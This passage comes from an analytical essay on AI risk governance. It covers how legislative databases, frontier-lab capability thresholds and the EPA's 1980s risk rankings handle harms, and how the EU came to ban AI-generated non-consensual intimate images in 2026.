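| Weapons & cyberattacks | 112 (16%) | 48 |
| Power centralization | 21 (3%) | 1 |
| False information | 91 (13%) | 25 |
| System security | 332 (49%) | 73 |

Power centralization stands out because the Delphi experts gave it an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, yet only one federal document covers it in detail. The gap is worth investigating, but it doesn't show that the US has no defenses, because AGORA generally excludes laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. Antitrust law, one of the main tools against concentrated economic power, is therefore mostly missing from AGORA.

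A mention shows even less than the table suggests, because the collection includes proposals that never became law and counts every document equally. For example, a section of a flood-monitoring law that names AI as a possible research priority for a fellowship program counts as much as a major executive order.

The scoring can also be wrong. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to find coverage where a document only uses the language of governance. The Initiative's older dashboard, the *AI Governance Map*, advised readers not to rely on the high rank of "governance failure" because the model didn't interpret that category well enough. Hung's team reports a rule against counting documents that describe oversight without explaining how it might fail. But the Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, which uses a snapshot from March 2026, says a systematic validation study is still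 under way.

Hung and colleagues also compare how often documents mention each sector with the Delphi experts' ratings of how vulnerable it is. For each risk, they convert a sector's rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtract the share of documents on that risk that mention the sector. Finance, for example, appears in 20% of the documents on fraud and scams, so a top vulnerability rating of 1 would give a gap of 0.8.

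That number is hard to interpret because the two quantities measure different things. A single law could protect a sector very well, and the sector's gap would still be close to 1 if hundreds of other documents didn't mention that sector. The researchers acknowledge that the scores can only rank sectors, not measure how large a gap is. Finance and health care have the largest gaps, but both have many general regulations that AGORA leaves out.

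*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) gives more weight to enforcement. It scores 21 governance instruments on 29 risks, with 0 for no coverage, 1 for a mention, 2 for some measures and 3 for measures with enforcement. The average was 0.64, but a low average doesn't show that risks are poorly covered. If every risk had one fully enforced law and the other 20 instruments ignored it, the average would be only 0.14. The highest score for each risk would be more informative.

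Even a perfect score would measure only what a text says. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* cites the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, who distinguishes between what regulators do, how companies respond and whether the underlying problem changes. He thinks change in the underlying problem is almost always the best test of a rule. For a hiring tool, that would mean checking how many qualified women get interviews.

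### Capability thresholds

Company safety policies are usually much narrower than laws. A typical policy covers a few severe dangers and sets capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked AI abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reached the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and the "Critical" level if it could create unprecedented ones. Severe harm meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI promised to have safeguards in place before releasing a High model and during the development of a Critical one.

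The best argument for thresholds is that developers can use them before anyone gets hurt. Nobody knows the probability of an AI-assisted pandemic, but experts can test whether a model helps a novice solve laboratory problems. If a company decides in advance which test results require stronger safeguards, its managers will find it harder to argue for an exception just before a launch. A short list of harms also helps developers concentrate expensive testing on the worst outcomes.

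Companies still use judgment to decide which dangers to track, and they can decide differently with much the same evidence available. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its 2023 framework but dropped the category in the 2025 version and left persuasion to other policies. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

Ziosi and colleagues raise the deeper objection that these thresholds use capability as a substitute for risk. They contrast this with Britain's nuclear industry, which sets limits on the risk of death itself. A risk above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Crossing a capability threshold mostly shows that a harm is possible, while its likelihood also depends on outside factors such as who wants to cause it.

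Suppose two companies have models with identical scores on a biology test. One company gives access only to vetted laboratories, and the other lets anyone download its model. Both models cross the same threshold, but the second creates more opportunities for an attack. A developer can require different safeguards for each kind of release, but to choose them it needs a scenario showing how the model's ability could lead to harm. Ziosi and colleagues cite recent proposals to set thresholds by modeling how an accident or attack would unfold.

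Harms to people's rights are harder to include in capability thresholds. A hiring program can discriminate against women even if it is far too simple to help someone build a weapon, and a test of its abilities wouldn't reveal the discrimination. A company whose safety policy consists only of capability thresholds will therefore miss much of the harm its products do. Some researchers have proposed thresholds for discrimination and socioeconomic harm, while others doubt that such harms can be described in terms of risk management.

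The paper also criticizes how developers use "marginal risk", the amount a new model adds compared with some baseline. If the baseline is a competitor's latest model, small increases can accumulate. For example, if each of ten releases adds 10% to the risk of the one before, the last is about 2.6 times as risky as the original baseline, even though each release could look acceptable by itself. A fixed limit, like the one for nuclear plants, would eventually stop the increase.

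### What the EPA's rankings changed

AI policies are too new to show whether rankings change public priorities over the long run, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers an older case. In 1986, its administrator, Lee Thomas, asked about 75 of the agency's managers and specialists to compare 31 environmental problems. They published the results in 1987 as *Unfinished Business*.

They made four separate rankings, for cancer, other illnesses, ecological damage, and "welfare" effects such as damage to crops and buildings. They never combined the four, so they did not have to weigh cancer cases against damage to lakes. Data were scarce, so they relied heavily on professional judgment. They assessed the risk that remained under existing controls, and did not consider the cost of reducing that risk or whether people accepted it voluntarily.

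The categories mostly followed the EPA's own laws and programs, so the list mixed pollutants, sources and places, and some problems overlapped. The AI subdomains for weapons and dangerous capabilities have the same weakness.

The rankings differed sharply from the EPA's spending.

| Relatively high risk, little EPA effort | Medium or low risk, much EPA effort |
|---|---|
| Indoor radon and other indoor air pollution | Active hazardous waste sites |
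| Global warming | Abandoned waste sites (the Superfund program) |
| Depletion of the ozone layer | Leaking underground storage tanks |

The report found that the agency's priorities matched public opinion better than they matched its experts' estimates. Congress created Superfund in 1980, after buried chemicals at Love Canal, in New York State, forced hundreds of families from their homes.

A mismatch between risk and spending doesn't prove that the money was wasted. The experts ranked only the risk that remained under existing programs, so a problem could rank low because a program was working well, and cutting that program's budget could have brought the risk back. The EPA also lacked the authority to act on some of the high-ranked problems, and Congress had ordered it to work on some of the lower-ranked ones.

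Thomas's successor, William Reilly, asked the EPA's Science Advisory Board to review the work. Its 1990 report, *Reducing Risk*, drew on 39 scientists and other experts. They identified groups of high risks, including climate change, habitat destruction and outdoor air pollution, but declined to rank every risk. They recommended directing effort to the best opportunities for reducing risk, which meant considering how tractable a problem was as well as how large.

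The reports changed how officials talked about priorities, and about two dozen states later did their own comparisons. The reports had much less effect on federal spending. In 1991, the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that the EPA's budget still reflected public concern and legal mandates more than scientists' views of risk. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan introduced a bill to give risk ranking a formal role, but Congress didn't pass it.

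Some highly ranked problems, such as ozone depletion and radon, did get more attention, but it is hard to credit the EPA's ranking because both were known problems before it. Scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, and countries signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer in September 1987. Radon became news after December 1984, when Stanley Watras, a Pennsylvania engineer, set off radiation alarms on his way into a nuclear plant because of the radon in his home. Congress passed a radon law in 1988.

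People also disagreed about whether ranking should guide policy at all. The law professor Donald Hornstein argued in 1992 that comparing total risks could hide questions of fairness, such as who bears a risk and who profits from it. An official may have good reason to clean up a waste site near a poor town even if radon kills more people nationally, so a budget that departs from the ranking may not be a mistake.

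The EPA's experience suggests that a ranking has little effect on spending when the people who make it don't control the budget. To change public priorities, a ranking of AI harms would need the support of legislators, who may respond more to the fears of local residents than to a ranking.

### The ban on fake nudes

Since December 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. This ban, the EU's newest on AI, lets us examine more directly whether lawmakers base rules on harm taxonomies or on visible incidents.

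The MIT taxonomy includes humiliating and sexual imagery in its subdomain on fraud and manipulation, and the EU's 2025 code of practice named non-consensual intimate images as a possible systemic risk. Yet the original EU AI Act dealt with deepfakes mainly by requiring labels. A label would have done little to help the schoolgirls in Almendralejo, Spain, whose classmates made fake nudes of them.

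The political push for the EU's ban on sexualized deepfakes came later. The ban followed international outrage over Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which had briefly let users make sexualized images of real people, according to Politico reporting relayed in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. A bill to amend the AI Act was already under way. On May 7, 2026, Parliament and the EU's member governments agreed on a version that included the ban, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*. The amended law entered into force on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

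Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament and one of the ban's architects, gave a further reason in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). He thought the European Commission had lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to address the problem through rules for online platforms, so he decided to target the technology.

The Grok scandal probably explains the timing, but a visible incident isn't always enough to produce a ban. The Almendralejo case made international news in September 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the original Act, but the Act passed without this ban. By 2026 there were far more victims, some of them prominent politicians, and legislators had a bill they could attach the ban to. The 2026 Singapore Consensus also regarded the methods for preventing such images as comparatively mature. Mass unemployment could become just as visible without giving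 legislators anything as obvious to prohibit.

According to the law's explanatory text, the ban applies to providers who intend a system to make such images. It also applies when such images are a foreseeable, reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Providers may still develop the underlying ability to generate images. Users break the rule only if they set out to make the prohibited material.

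The ban also may not cover one of the images that provoked it. UA.News mentions a fake picture of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini, but the explanatory text excludes realistic, partly nude images that show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. An incident can lead legislators to consider a harm even if the resulting rule doesn't cover that incident.

The Act requires regular reviews of its list of banned practices, which could give taxonomies more influence. Researchers could use these reviews to propose adding harms to the list before a scandal occurs. To test whether taxonomies influence the law, someone could record which proposals appeared in taxonomies, which had made the news, and which became law.

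Early enforcement was weak. On the ban's first day, nine of the EU's ten most popular "undressing" websites were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited by UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia hadn't yet appointed regulators. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and that the Commission had asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps. In Entrevue, the law professor Philipp Hacker predicted that the ban would make the images harder to create and push large companies to improve their safeguards. Repeating the website count in a year would be a simple way to test that prediction, though counting victims would be a better one.
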